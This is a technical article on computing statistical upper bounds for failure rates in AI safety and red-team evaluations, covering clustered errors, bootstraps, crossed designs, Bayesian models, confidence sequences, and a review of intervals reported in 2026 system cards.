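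Clusters of very different sizes are a common source of trouble. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) lists one or a few dominant clusters as a main reason why the usual formula fails. An alternative is the *jackknife*, in which the evaluator leaves out one cluster at a time and recomputes the failure rate. If p̂₋g is the rate without cluster g, the variance is

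(G − 1)/G × Σ (p̂₋g − p̂)².

For clusters of equal size, this gives the same answer as the corrected formula. Suppose instead that one template supplies 500 items with a 20% failure rate, while 20 other templates supply 25 items each with a 5% failure rate. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points and the jackknife gives 7.4, because leaving out the large template lowers the overall rate from 12.5% to 5%. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife version typically gives the most reliable tests, although it can be too cautious. A large gap between the two standard errors suggests that the result depends on a single cluster.

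In a log of real conversations, people may have labelled only some of the responses. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* studies a *doubly robust* estimate for this case, with responses clustered by user. The estimate combines a prediction of each response's label with an estimate of its chance of being labelled. In large samples, the combined estimate is correct if either the predictions or the estimated chances are correct.

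### Resampling clusters

In the *cluster bootstrap*, the evaluator draws G clusters with replacement, keeps all the items in each, computes the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these rates can serve as the upper bound. The *hierarchical bootstrap* adds a second step, drawing items with replacement within each chosen cluster. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of how language models learn to complete sentences with the right name, resamples sentence templates and then the prompts within each template.

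Anglin compared the two methods in the earlier simulation of texts from different people, with ρ near 0.1 and two-sided 95% intervals. With about 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and its coverage was below 90% for fewer than 20 people. When Anglin added an imaginary person with one success and one failure to the data from 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with the imaginary person had close to 95% coverage, and the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was too high.

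The hierarchical bootstrap does better with 30 texts per person because two errors happen to cancel. Differences between people's observed averages already include the randomness of individual texts, so the second step counts that randomness twice. With 30 texts per person and ρ = 0.1, this adds about 22% to the variance, which roughly offsets the underestimate from having only 20 people. The increase is too large with three texts per person (about 50%) and would be too small in the running example, which has 50 items per template and ρ = 0.2 (only 7%). A clustered standard error with a t quantile is therefore a safer default than either bootstrap.

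In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns, based on extensive simulations, against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average unless the sampling scheme is complicated.

A bootstrap is especially unreliable when there are very few units at the top level. *GraSP* (2026), a study of AI agents that combine skills, draws three runs with replacement from its three runs, then draws tasks within each. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% in each tail of a 95% interval. If runs were the only source of error, the interval would therefore extend from the lowest run to the highest. It would miss the true value whenever all three runs fell on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if errors are symmetric,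 so coverage would be 75%.

### When there are few clusters

The *wild cluster bootstrap* is popular among economists for data with few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the restricted version, which assumes a candidate value and tests it, in most analyses. For an upper bound on a failure rate, it works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate rate p₀, and compute Yg − p₀mg for every cluster.
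2. Add up these differences and divide by the clustered standard error of the sum.
3. Flip a coin for each cluster, reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands tails, and recompute the ratio. Repeat this many times, or go through all 2ᴳ patterns of signs.
4. Reject p₀ if at most 5% of the ratios are as low as the one from the real data.
5. Report the highest rate that the test does not reject.

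Four clusters have only 16 possible patterns of signs, and the real data are one of them, so the share in step 4 is always at least 6.25%. The method therefore needs at least five clusters to give a 95% bound.

Theory supports the method for a small, fixed number of clusters only under restrictive conditions. *Randomization Inference* (2024) and *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) both cite work by Canay and colleagues, who require the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly across clusters. The second paper notes that they also require the clusters to be large. A plain failure rate has no explanatory variables, so the first condition mainly means that the clusters should be similar in size. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method fails when the cluster totals have such heavy tails that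 their variance is infinite. A log with a few extremely long conversations could come close to having such heavy tails.

Reversing signs also assumes that a cluster is as likely to be a given amount above the true rate as below it. Failure rates of attack templates are usually skewed, so this assumption is doubtful. In the running example, one template in five fails about 37% of the time and the others about 3%. A test with five such templates has a 33% chance of including none of the high-failure ones. All the template rates would then be close to 3%, and neither a t quantile nor the wild bootstrap would give a bound as high as the true rate of 10%. The approximate coverage of the 95% bound with a t quantile, for 50 items per template, is as follows:

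| Templates | Chance of no high-failure template | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 87% |
| 20 | 1% | 90% |

The only real remedy is to test more templates. A bound from just a handful should be treated as rough, even with every correction applied.

### Requests paired with every attack

Suppose a crossed design pairs N requests with T attacks. The variance of a single item has three parts: V_request for differences between requests, V_attack for differences between attacks, and V_rest for everything else. If the requests and attacks are random draws from larger populations, the variance of the observed rate is

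Var(p̂) = V_request/N + V_attack/T + V_rest/(NT).

With 100 requests, 10 attacks and a failure rate of 10%, the variance of one item is 0.09. If requests account for 20% of that variance, attacks for 10% and the rest for 70%, the three terms in the variance of the average are 0.00018 for requests, 0.0009 for attacks and 0.000063 for the rest. The standard error is then 3.4 percentage points. Attacks account for a tenth of the variance of one item but almost four-fifths of the variance of the average, because there are only ten of them.

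| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Items treated as independent | 0.95 |
| Clustered by request | 1.6 |
| Clustered by attack | 3.1 |
| Both | 3.4 |

Clustering by request does not account for variation between attacks, because every request faces the same ten attacks. If those attacks happen to be weak, all the request averages are too low by the same amount, and comparing requests does not reveal the error. With the multiplier of 1.83 for ten attacks, the 95% upper bound is 16.2%, while the formula for independent items gives 11.6%.

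An evaluator can estimate the full variance as follows:

1. Compute the variance of the request averages and divide it by N.
2. Compute the variance of the attack averages and divide it by T.
3. For each item, subtract its request average and its attack average from the outcome and add p̂. Divide the sum of the squared results by (N − 1)(T − 1), then by NT.
4. Add the first two numbers and subtract the third, which both of them include.

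In the same calculation, extra test items reduce the standard error more when they come from new attacks than from new requests. Doubling the requests to 200 lowers it from 3.4 to 3.2 points, while doubling the attacks to 20 adds the same number of items and lowers it to 2.6.

A hierarchical bootstrap understates the standard error here if it treats the attacks as nested within requests. Drawing requests and then separately drawing attacks for each one gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, half the correct value, because differences between attacks average out over 100 separate draws. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, proposes a bootstrap that draws scenarios, then environment settings within each scenario, then repeated attempts. It rightly warns that resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. But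 if all scenarios use the same few settings, this bootstrap will also understate the uncertainty about new settings. In *GraSP*, the same tasks recur in all three runs, so drawing them separately for each run makes their share of the variance about a third of its real size.

### Subsampling in two directions

*Subsampling Under Two-way Clustering with Serial Correlation* (Miao, 2026) extends block subsampling to tables of data, such as firms observed over many years. Each outcome depends on a firm effect, a year effect and independent noise. The firm effects are independent draws. The year effects may depend on each other, but they must form a stationary and strongly mixing sequence.

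1. Divide the N firms at random into groups of b.
2. Combine each group with every run of l consecutive years, out of T years in total.
3. Compute the average in each of these smaller tables, and the variance of these averages.
4. Multiply the variance by b/N to rescale it to the full table.

The theory requires b and l to grow while b/N and l/T shrink to zero, with b/l approaching N/T so that a smaller table has the same proportions as the full one. Miao also offers a quantile version that works for some averages with a non-normal limiting distribution, but there is no tested rule for choosing its subsample size.

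Miao tested 95% intervals for a regression slope in simulations. With 50 firms and 50 years, intervals from the quantile version covered the true slope 93% of the time when the years were independent, but only 71% of the time when neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.75. With 400 firms and 400 years, coverage in these two cases was 95% and 90%. The variance version, which chooses l from the data, had 94.5% and 87% coverage with 50 firms and 50 years.

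A typical crossed benchmark meets some of Miao's assumptions. Requests can take the place of firms if they are independent draws from one population, which rules out a fixed mix of hazards. Attacks can take the place of years even though they have no natural order, because independent draws are stationary and mixing in any order. The main obstacle is that there are only 10 attacks, so l can't be both large and a small fraction of the total. With groups of 20 requests and pairs of attacks, the typical standard error in the example would be about right, at 3.4 points, but only because the small tables inflate the noise by about as much as centring lowers the rest. The estimate would also be very noisy, because it would use only five separate pairs of attacks. The variance formula in the previous subsection is simpler and better in this case.

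The method is more useful for a fixed set of prompts that evaluators run against a deployed service every day for several months. Conditions on one day resemble those on the next. Ordinary block subsampling over the days would ignore the differences between prompts, while clustering by prompt would ignore the dependence between nearby days. Each model version still needs a separate bound.

Some items are linked irregularly, for example when testers write new prompts by modifying earlier ones. Kojevnikov (2021), in *The Bootstrap for Network Dependent Processes*, treats such data as a network and measures distance by the links between items. Kojevnikov points out that block bootstraps and subsampling need ordered blocks of nearby observations, which a network doesn't have, and proposes two other methods. The first builds blocks from each item's neighbours. The second multiplies the deviations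 by random weights that are correlated for nearby items, and it works under weaker conditions. Both require dependence to fade with distance in a network that is not too dense. A crossed benchmark fails this requirement because any two items are at most two links apart, one that changes the attack and one that changes the request.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model describes how the failure rates of different templates are distributed and estimates this distribution from all the data together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software for such models from the UK's AI Security Institute. For a safety test, the model could be

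logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + (template effect) + (request effect),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The template effects come from a normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation, and so do the request effects. The evaluator specifies a *prior*, which states how plausible the different values of β₀ and the standard deviations are before the test. The software combines the prior with the data and returns a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the model and the prior are right. The model can handle nested and crossed designs, unequal clusters and repeated runs.

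Estimates for small clusters move toward the overall average, an effect called *partial pooling*. Suppose template rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 3.6, as in the earlier simulation model. A template with one failure in two items then has an estimated rate of (1 + 0.4)/(2 + 4), or 23%, while a template with 25 failures in 50 items has an estimated rate of 47%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 data points per group.

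In the logit model, β₀ gives the failure rate of a typical template, not the average over templates. If the template effects have a standard deviation of 2, a typical template may fail 3% of the time while the average is 10%. A bound on the failure rate for new templates has to average the rate over the distribution of template effects. That average accounts for the variation between templates, which the model of Llewellyn and colleagues, described earlier, leaves out.

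*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with ordinary intervals, an item bootstrap and a cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage, because a strong prior can keep a wrong estimate stable.

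Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured coverage by simulating tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each, using 20,000 data sets for each number of clusters. They drew the average success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1. Each cluster's rate came from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where d followed an exponential distribution with mean 1. In this model ρ = 1/(d + 1), which is about 0.6 on average, so the dependence was strong.

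Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Miller's clustered standard error, with normal quantiles, gave intervals that were too narrow in the smaller tests, in large part because those tests had few clusters. Even if cluster averages were exactly normal, its nominal 95% intervals would have 60% coverage with 2 clusters, 87% with 6, 93% with 20 and 94% with 60. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and using t quantiles would correct the coverage for normal averages, but not for averages that are often exactly 0 or 1.

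The comparison favours the Bayesian model because the simulated rates came from the same distributions as its priors, which automatically gives Bayesian intervals the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard methods. However, coverage that is good on average over many possible rates can still be poor at the low failure rates that matter for safety.

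Their method is simple enough to adapt to an upper bound:

1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors, with θ now standing for the failure rate.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of failures in every template. This probability comes from the *beta-binomial* distribution.
3. Draw values of θ with replacement in proportion to the weights.
4. Report the 95th percentile of these values.

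Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 pairs. In the running example, few of them would lie near a failure rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.2, so the evaluator would need many more. Their prior for d also gives only a 1.8% chance that ρ is below 0.2. With few templates, this prior pushes the bound up. That caution suits a safety claim, but the bound may reflect the prior more than the data. An evaluator should therefore report the bound under at least one other reasonable prior, especially when failures are rare.

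Repeated runs can need a similar model. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that agents' results often vary more between runs than they would if the attempts were independent. Adding one parameter for this extra variation made their model fit much better on a maths test and a tool-use test.

### Testers who adapt

When red-team testers learn from earlier attempts, there may be no independent clusters. The exercise may also have no fixed length, because testers stop when they have found enough or when the results look good. This makes an ordinary upper confidence bound unreliable. Suppose the true failure rate is 12% and an evaluator recomputes the bound after every independent attempt. The bound is certain to fall below 12% if the test goes on long enough.

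A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one after each attempt, that all hold at once with a stated probability. The proof uses a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value after the next step, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game.

Let pᵢ be the probability that attempt i produces an unsafe response, given everything that happened before it. The evaluator picks a number λ above zero before the test and sets c = 1 − e^(−λ). The capital starts at 1, and attempt i multiplies it by

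e^(−λXᵢ) / (1 − cpᵢ).

The expected value of the numerator is 1 − pᵢ + pᵢe^(−λ), which equals the denominator. The game is therefore fair however the testers choose their attempts. By Ville's inequality, capital that starts at 1 and can't become negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Solving for the average of the pᵢ gives a bound that holds after every attempt at once, with a probability of at least 95%:

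average of p₁ to pₙ ≤ [1 − e^(−(λS + 3.00)/n)] / c,

where S is the number of failures so far and 3.00 is the natural logarithm of 20. The testers can stop whenever they like. The judge and the model can even change during the test.

The table shows the added width for an observed rate of 10% and λ = 0.25, a value that works well for about 1,000 attempts. The middle column is the usual bound for independent items and a fixed number of attempts.

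| Attempts | Usual bound | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| 500 | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% |

At 1,000 attempts, the margin is about 1.6 times as wide. With a single λ, the margin never falls below 1.2 points at this rate, no matter how long the test is. Combining the capital from several values of λ avoids that limit but makes the bound slightly looser elsewhere.

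*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a two-sided confidence sequence to decide when to stop sampling responses to one prompt. Its margin for an error rate of δ is √[log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)], or 5.5 points after 1,000 responses with δ = 0.05. This is about three times the usual ±1.9 points at a 10% failure rate, partly because the formula doesn't account for outcomes varying less when the failure rate is low. The margin would have to be slightly larger to hold at all times, because the formula allows error probabilities of δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on at successive doublings of n, and their sum is infinite.

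A confidence sequence bounds the average risk of the attempts the testers made, which differs from the failure rate on a fixed list. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system that learns where to search next, found a higher failure rate than a fixed test for every model that had a baseline. Its rate depends on both how well the search worked and how safe the model is.

The average can also understate the current risk when testers improve as they go. In the earlier example of testers whose success rate climbs from 2% to 18%, the bound after 1,000 attempts is 12.5%, although the risk per attempt has reached 18%. If the evaluator decides in advance to use only the last 100 attempts and they include 17 failures, the bound is about 27% with λ = 0.6. It is often better to stop searching, freeze the best attack, and run it on new requests not used in the search. The items then no longer depend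 on the testers' choices, so the evaluator can use an ordinary or clustered bound for that attack.

Evaluators estimating the average on a fixed benchmark can choose questions adaptively if they choose at random with known probabilities and give more weight to results from questions that were unlikely to be chosen. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops confidence sequences for this setting. It also cites an analysis suggesting that choosing questions uniformly at random may work about as well as adaptive selection.

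A confidence sequence doesn't solve the problem of shared templates either. After several responses to one template, the chance of failure on the next item is close to that template's own rate. The 12.5% bound in the running example therefore applies only to these 20 templates. To cover new templates, the evaluator can treat each template's failure rate as one observation between 0 and 1 and apply the same formula, which remains valid. With 20 templates, an average of 10% and λ = 1.5, the bound is 33%, much higher than the 15.4% from the t quantile. However, its 95% coverage holds for any distribution of template rates, including the skewed one for which the t bound has about 90% coverage.

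### Matching the method to the data

The table assumes that the test has enough failures to estimate the variance. If it has few or none, the evaluator should instead count the clusters that contain a failure and use the exact bound for that count.

| Data | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Long log without reliable labels, with dependence that fades | Failure rate in similar use | Block subsampling (variance form) or block bootstrap, separately for each model version |
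| New prompts from the same source every hour or day | Average over that source and period | Block subsampling or block bootstrap |
| At least 20 known clusters of similar size | New templates or conversations | Clustered standard error with a t quantile |
| Fewer clusters, or one that dominates | New templates or conversations | Jackknife and a hierarchical model, as rough figures until more clusters are available |
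| Fixed templates with new requests | These templates | Variance within each template |
| Every request paired with every attack | New requests and new attacks | Crossed variance formula |
| Same prompts every day for months | New prompts on similar days | Miao's two-way subsampling |
| Several levels with few items in some groups | New groups, or each group separately | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
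| Testers who adapt or stop early | Average risk of the attempts made | Confidence sequence |

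## Reporting the bound and checking someone else's

In the running example, the same 1,000 responses gave bounds from 11.4% to 15.4%, depending on the target, the order of the responses in the file and the block length. If a report omits these details, readers can't tell which of these bounds it gives. Evaluators should publish enough for a reviewer to repeat the calculation, or at least to judge whether the bound is likely to be too high or too low.

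### What to report

The middle column shows what the evaluator in the running example could write.

| Entry | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target | New role-play templates with new fraud requests | Differences between templates are sampling error only if the claim covers new templates |
| Items and clusters | 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, 50 each | The number of templates limits the precision more than the number of prompts |
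| Item order | Sorted by template | Shuffling would cut the standard error from 2.5 to 0.9 points with blocks of 50 |
| Block length and how the evaluator chose it | Whole templates, fixed before the test | An evaluator who chooses afterwards can pick the length with the lowest bound |
| Bound at other lengths | 13.4% for 25 items, 14.1% for 50, 14.4% for 100 | A steady rise suggests that short blocks cut through the dependence |
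| Failures per cluster | 74 of the 100 failures in 4 templates | One or two templates may decide the result |
| What stayed fixed | One judge, one wording of its instructions, one temperature | The bound leaves out the error from these choices |

The failure counts are the most useful entry, because a reviewer who has them doesn't need the blocks. If four templates have 18 or 19 failures each and the other 16 have one or two, the clustered standard error is 3.1 percentage points and the bound is 15.4%. An evaluator who doesn't want to help attackers can publish the counts without the templates' wording.

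The evaluator should also give the confidence level, the formula, and the meaning of any "±". A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% margin will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* sets a good example by giving both the number of scoring criteria (1,404) and the number of conversations they come from (354), and by stating that its main intervals come from resampling conversations.

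### Error from the judge, the wording and the temperature

The last row of the table matters more than it may seem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much a safety result depends on choices that evaluators usually make once and don't revisit. Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories, and collected responses from four models, keeping 141 responses after three exclusions. Three judge models each scored every response as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgments cost about $12.

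The judges found 94% of the responses safe on average. The largest part of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Messing estimates that using one judge instead of averaging three would roughly double the variance of the overall rate.

To measure coverage, Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature as a separate evaluation. The ordinary 95% interval contained the average over all combinations in 80% of these evaluations, and an interval that allowed for the extra variation contained it in 93%. On another task, rating the political ideology of texts, the figures were 49% and 93%.

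The 80% figure probably makes the ordinary interval look better than it is. All 45 evaluations used the same 141 responses, so the interval's allowance for a new sample of items made it wider than this test required. The target was also the average verdict of three judges, which may be wrong.

More data makes this problem worse. Part of the error in an observed rate comes from the sample of items and shrinks like 1/√n. The rest comes from the choice of judge, wording and temperature, and does not shrink as items are added. The ordinary interval covers only the first part. In Messing's simulation, the coverage of a two-sided 95% interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Under the simulation's settings, the fixed part has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the scoring scale, while the part from the items falls from about 0.08 to 0.008. With 2,000 items, the interval therefore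 extends only 0.015 either side of an estimate that is typically off by 0.2.

Messing made the effects of judge, wording and temperature similar in size for this simulation, so the 5% is not a forecast for safety tests. A one-sided bound also loses less coverage than a two-sided interval, because an error in the cautious direction doesn't reduce its coverage. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the items are independent, and the choice of judge shifts the measured rate up or down with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The usual 95% bound then holds in 87% of evaluations with 1,000 items, 68% with 10,000 and 56% with 100,000, approaching 50% as the number of items grows.

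Since all blocks share the same judge, the evaluator has to vary the judge on at least part of the test. For a first estimate, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, with a second judge on some items. In the AILuminate data, using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost.

These estimates rely on alternative wordings written by a language model, and people's wordings might differ more. Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Messing's simulations also leave out rates above 90% or below 10%, where most safety results lie. The 141 responses come from only 36 prompts, but the statistical model has no term for what responses to the same prompt have in common.

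The same variation lets developers choose a flattering result. In a simulation based on the safety data, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained about 6 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report how many configurations they tried.

### Intervals in the system cards of 2026

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, introduces a 12-scenario test of election-related misuse in which a simulated user gradually escalates its requests. Each scenario runs ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations. Claude Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 88% (± 6%) of them and Claude Mythos 5 in 93% (± 5%).

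Both margins match 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/120), the formula for 120 independent conversations. This formula is adequate, and even slightly cautious, if the target is these 12 scenarios. If the scenarios represent election misuse in general, the ten conversations in each form a cluster, and the ± 6% would become about ± 11% with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and ± 15% with 0.5, including the correction for only 12 clusters. The card does not specify which target the interval is for. Anthropic's own *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on "the unit of randomization", which for new scenarios would be the scenario.

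Another test in the July card has no interval. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time. According to a note under the table, the best scores are highlighted without accounting for the margin of error. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 13.1% if all 610 runs were independent, and 17.7% if all ten runs of each request had the same outcome.

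Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports many more intervals. Its main test covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% (± 0.73%) of the time, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Opus 5. Neither the table nor the text beside it defines "±" or gives the number of prompts.

A reviewer can still work backwards from the margin to the number of responses. If "±" is a 95% margin for independent responses, that number is 1.96² × p̂(1 − p̂)/margin². This gives about 53,000 for Opus 5 and 26,000 for Fable 5. The factor of two makes sense, because Anthropic pools runs with and without extended thinking for models that offer both, and Fable 5 has only one setting. For Fable 5.1, the formula gives about 28,000 with the system prompt from claude.ai but only 3,600 without it. Anthropic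 may have used fewer prompts in the second case or computed the margin differently, but it doesn't explain the gap in the card.

The card doesn't mention whether the prompts in its seven languages are translations of each other. If they are, the seven versions of each request form a cluster, as the ten versions of each maths problem did in Miller's data. With the correlation of about 0.3 found there, Opus 5's ± 0.16% would become about ± 0.27%.

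The reported intervals have another weakness near 0% and 100%. For child safety requests, Fable 5.1's harmless rate is 99.90% (± 0.15%), an interval that extends past 100%. A margin that large relative to the 0.10% failure rate implies only about two failures. With two failures, the exact method would give an upper bound of about 0.36% on the failure rate, while the printed interval gives 0.25%.

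Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no interval. In the July card, Fable 5 with the claude.ai prompt responded appropriately in 96% (± 6%) of conversations about suicide and self-harm. In September, after what Anthropic calls routine evaluation updates, the figure was 100% with no margin. The margins for similar models suggest that this test used about 50 conversations. Even if the conversations were independent, 50 without a failure would only put the failure rate below 5.8%.

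The September card reports several conditions that stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in the multi-turn tests, and the results exclude the deployed model's extra safeguards. Anthropic also attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to one policy area, illegal substances. A table of failures by policy area would let reviewers check how much one area affects the overall rate.

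Some developers qualify their results in words. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is true, but a reader also needs to know how many independent tests produced no failures.

Most of the 13 benchmarks and annotation studies Messing surveyed gave no interval. AILuminate's developers describe a way to compute bounds from the judges' error rates, but the public leaderboard shows only a grade.

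### Official guidance

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, gives the most detailed official guidance on these intervals. Keller and colleagues urge evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. They apply generalized linear mixed models, which are close relatives of the hierarchical models in the previous section, to results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks.

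For generalized accuracy, these models gave narrower intervals than the simple average. NIST notes that the models need more assumptions but also offer some ways to check them. The summary describes splitting the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. For a templated safety test, the evaluator would have to add a term for templates, because without one a narrower interval could be less accurate.

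Other guidance is broader. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, includes a stage for analysis and reporting, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends using diverse items, so that shared quirks affect the result less, and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But it excludes red-team tests, refusal tests and the interpretation of results. A reviewer of a safety bound can use its advice on test design, but it has no standard for the bound.

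### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can go through these checks in order. The first few take only minutes.

1. Compare the target with the claim. If the claim is about attacks in general and the interval is for a fixed list, the bound leaves out the differences between attacks and is probably too low.
2. Recompute the bound with the formula for independent items. If it matches the published one and the items share templates, the evaluator either ignored the dependence or lost it by reordering the file.
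3. Look at the bound for several block lengths. If it keeps rising, the blocks are too short or the failure rate changes along the file. If it is flat in a shuffled file, that is no reassurance.
4. Compute p̂ × (1 + √(b/n)). If this equals the published bound, the quantile method has reached its ceiling, and the bound may be far too low.
5. Count the clusters and the failures in each. With few clusters, or most failures in one of them, even a clustered bound is rough.
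6. Look for rates of 0% or 100% without an interval. The exact bound for the number of independent clusters shows how much the clean result can support.
7. Find out how the evaluator checked the judge. High overall agreement with people can hide many missed failures when failures are rare.
8. Ask how many judges, settings and file orders the evaluator tried. If the published one is the best of several, both the rate and the bound are likely to be too low.

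Suppose a developer reports that a model "resists jailbreak attacks" and sets a limit of 4% on the failure rate. The test has 4,000 prompts, made from 40 attack templates with 100 different requests each. The model failed on 100 prompts, or 2.5%. With the prompts in random order, block subsampling with blocks of 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The developer adds that the bound is the same for blocks of 50 and 200, and that the judge agreed with people on 98% of 200 randomly chosen responses.

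The claim covers jailbreaks in general, so the templates should count as a sample. The formula for independent items also gives 2.9%, which suggests that the blocks captured none of the dependence between prompts with the same template. The random order explains both this and why the block length makes no difference. The quantile ceiling for blocks of 100 is also 2.9%, so the reviewer can't tell from the number alone which form the developer used.

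An appendix lists the failures per template. One template has 46, two others have 18 and 12, another 24 have one each, and 13 have none. The clustered standard error is 1.23 percentage points, about five times what it would be if the items were independent. The multiplier for 40 clusters is 1.68, which gives a bound of 4.6%, above the developer's limit.

Even the 4.6% figure is unreliable, because it depends heavily on one template. Without that template, the failure rate would be 1.4%. Finding one such template in 40 is compatible with up to 11.3% of all templates being like it. At a failure rate of 46%, those templates alone would add about 5 percentage points to the overall rate.

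The check on the judge is also weak, because a judge that called every response safe would agree with people about 97.5% of the time. If the judge misses one unsafe response in five and raises no false alarms, the true count of unsafe responses is about 125, and the bound rises from 4.6% to about 5.7%. To estimate how often the judge misses unsafe responses, people would have to review many more responses, including enough unsafe ones.

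The reviewer can accept 2.9% as a bound for new requests in these 40 templates, as scored by this judge. The developer needs more templates to support the broader claim. A test with 100 new templates and 20 requests each would use half as many prompts as before, and would give a bound of about 3.9% if the failure rate and correlation stayed the same.
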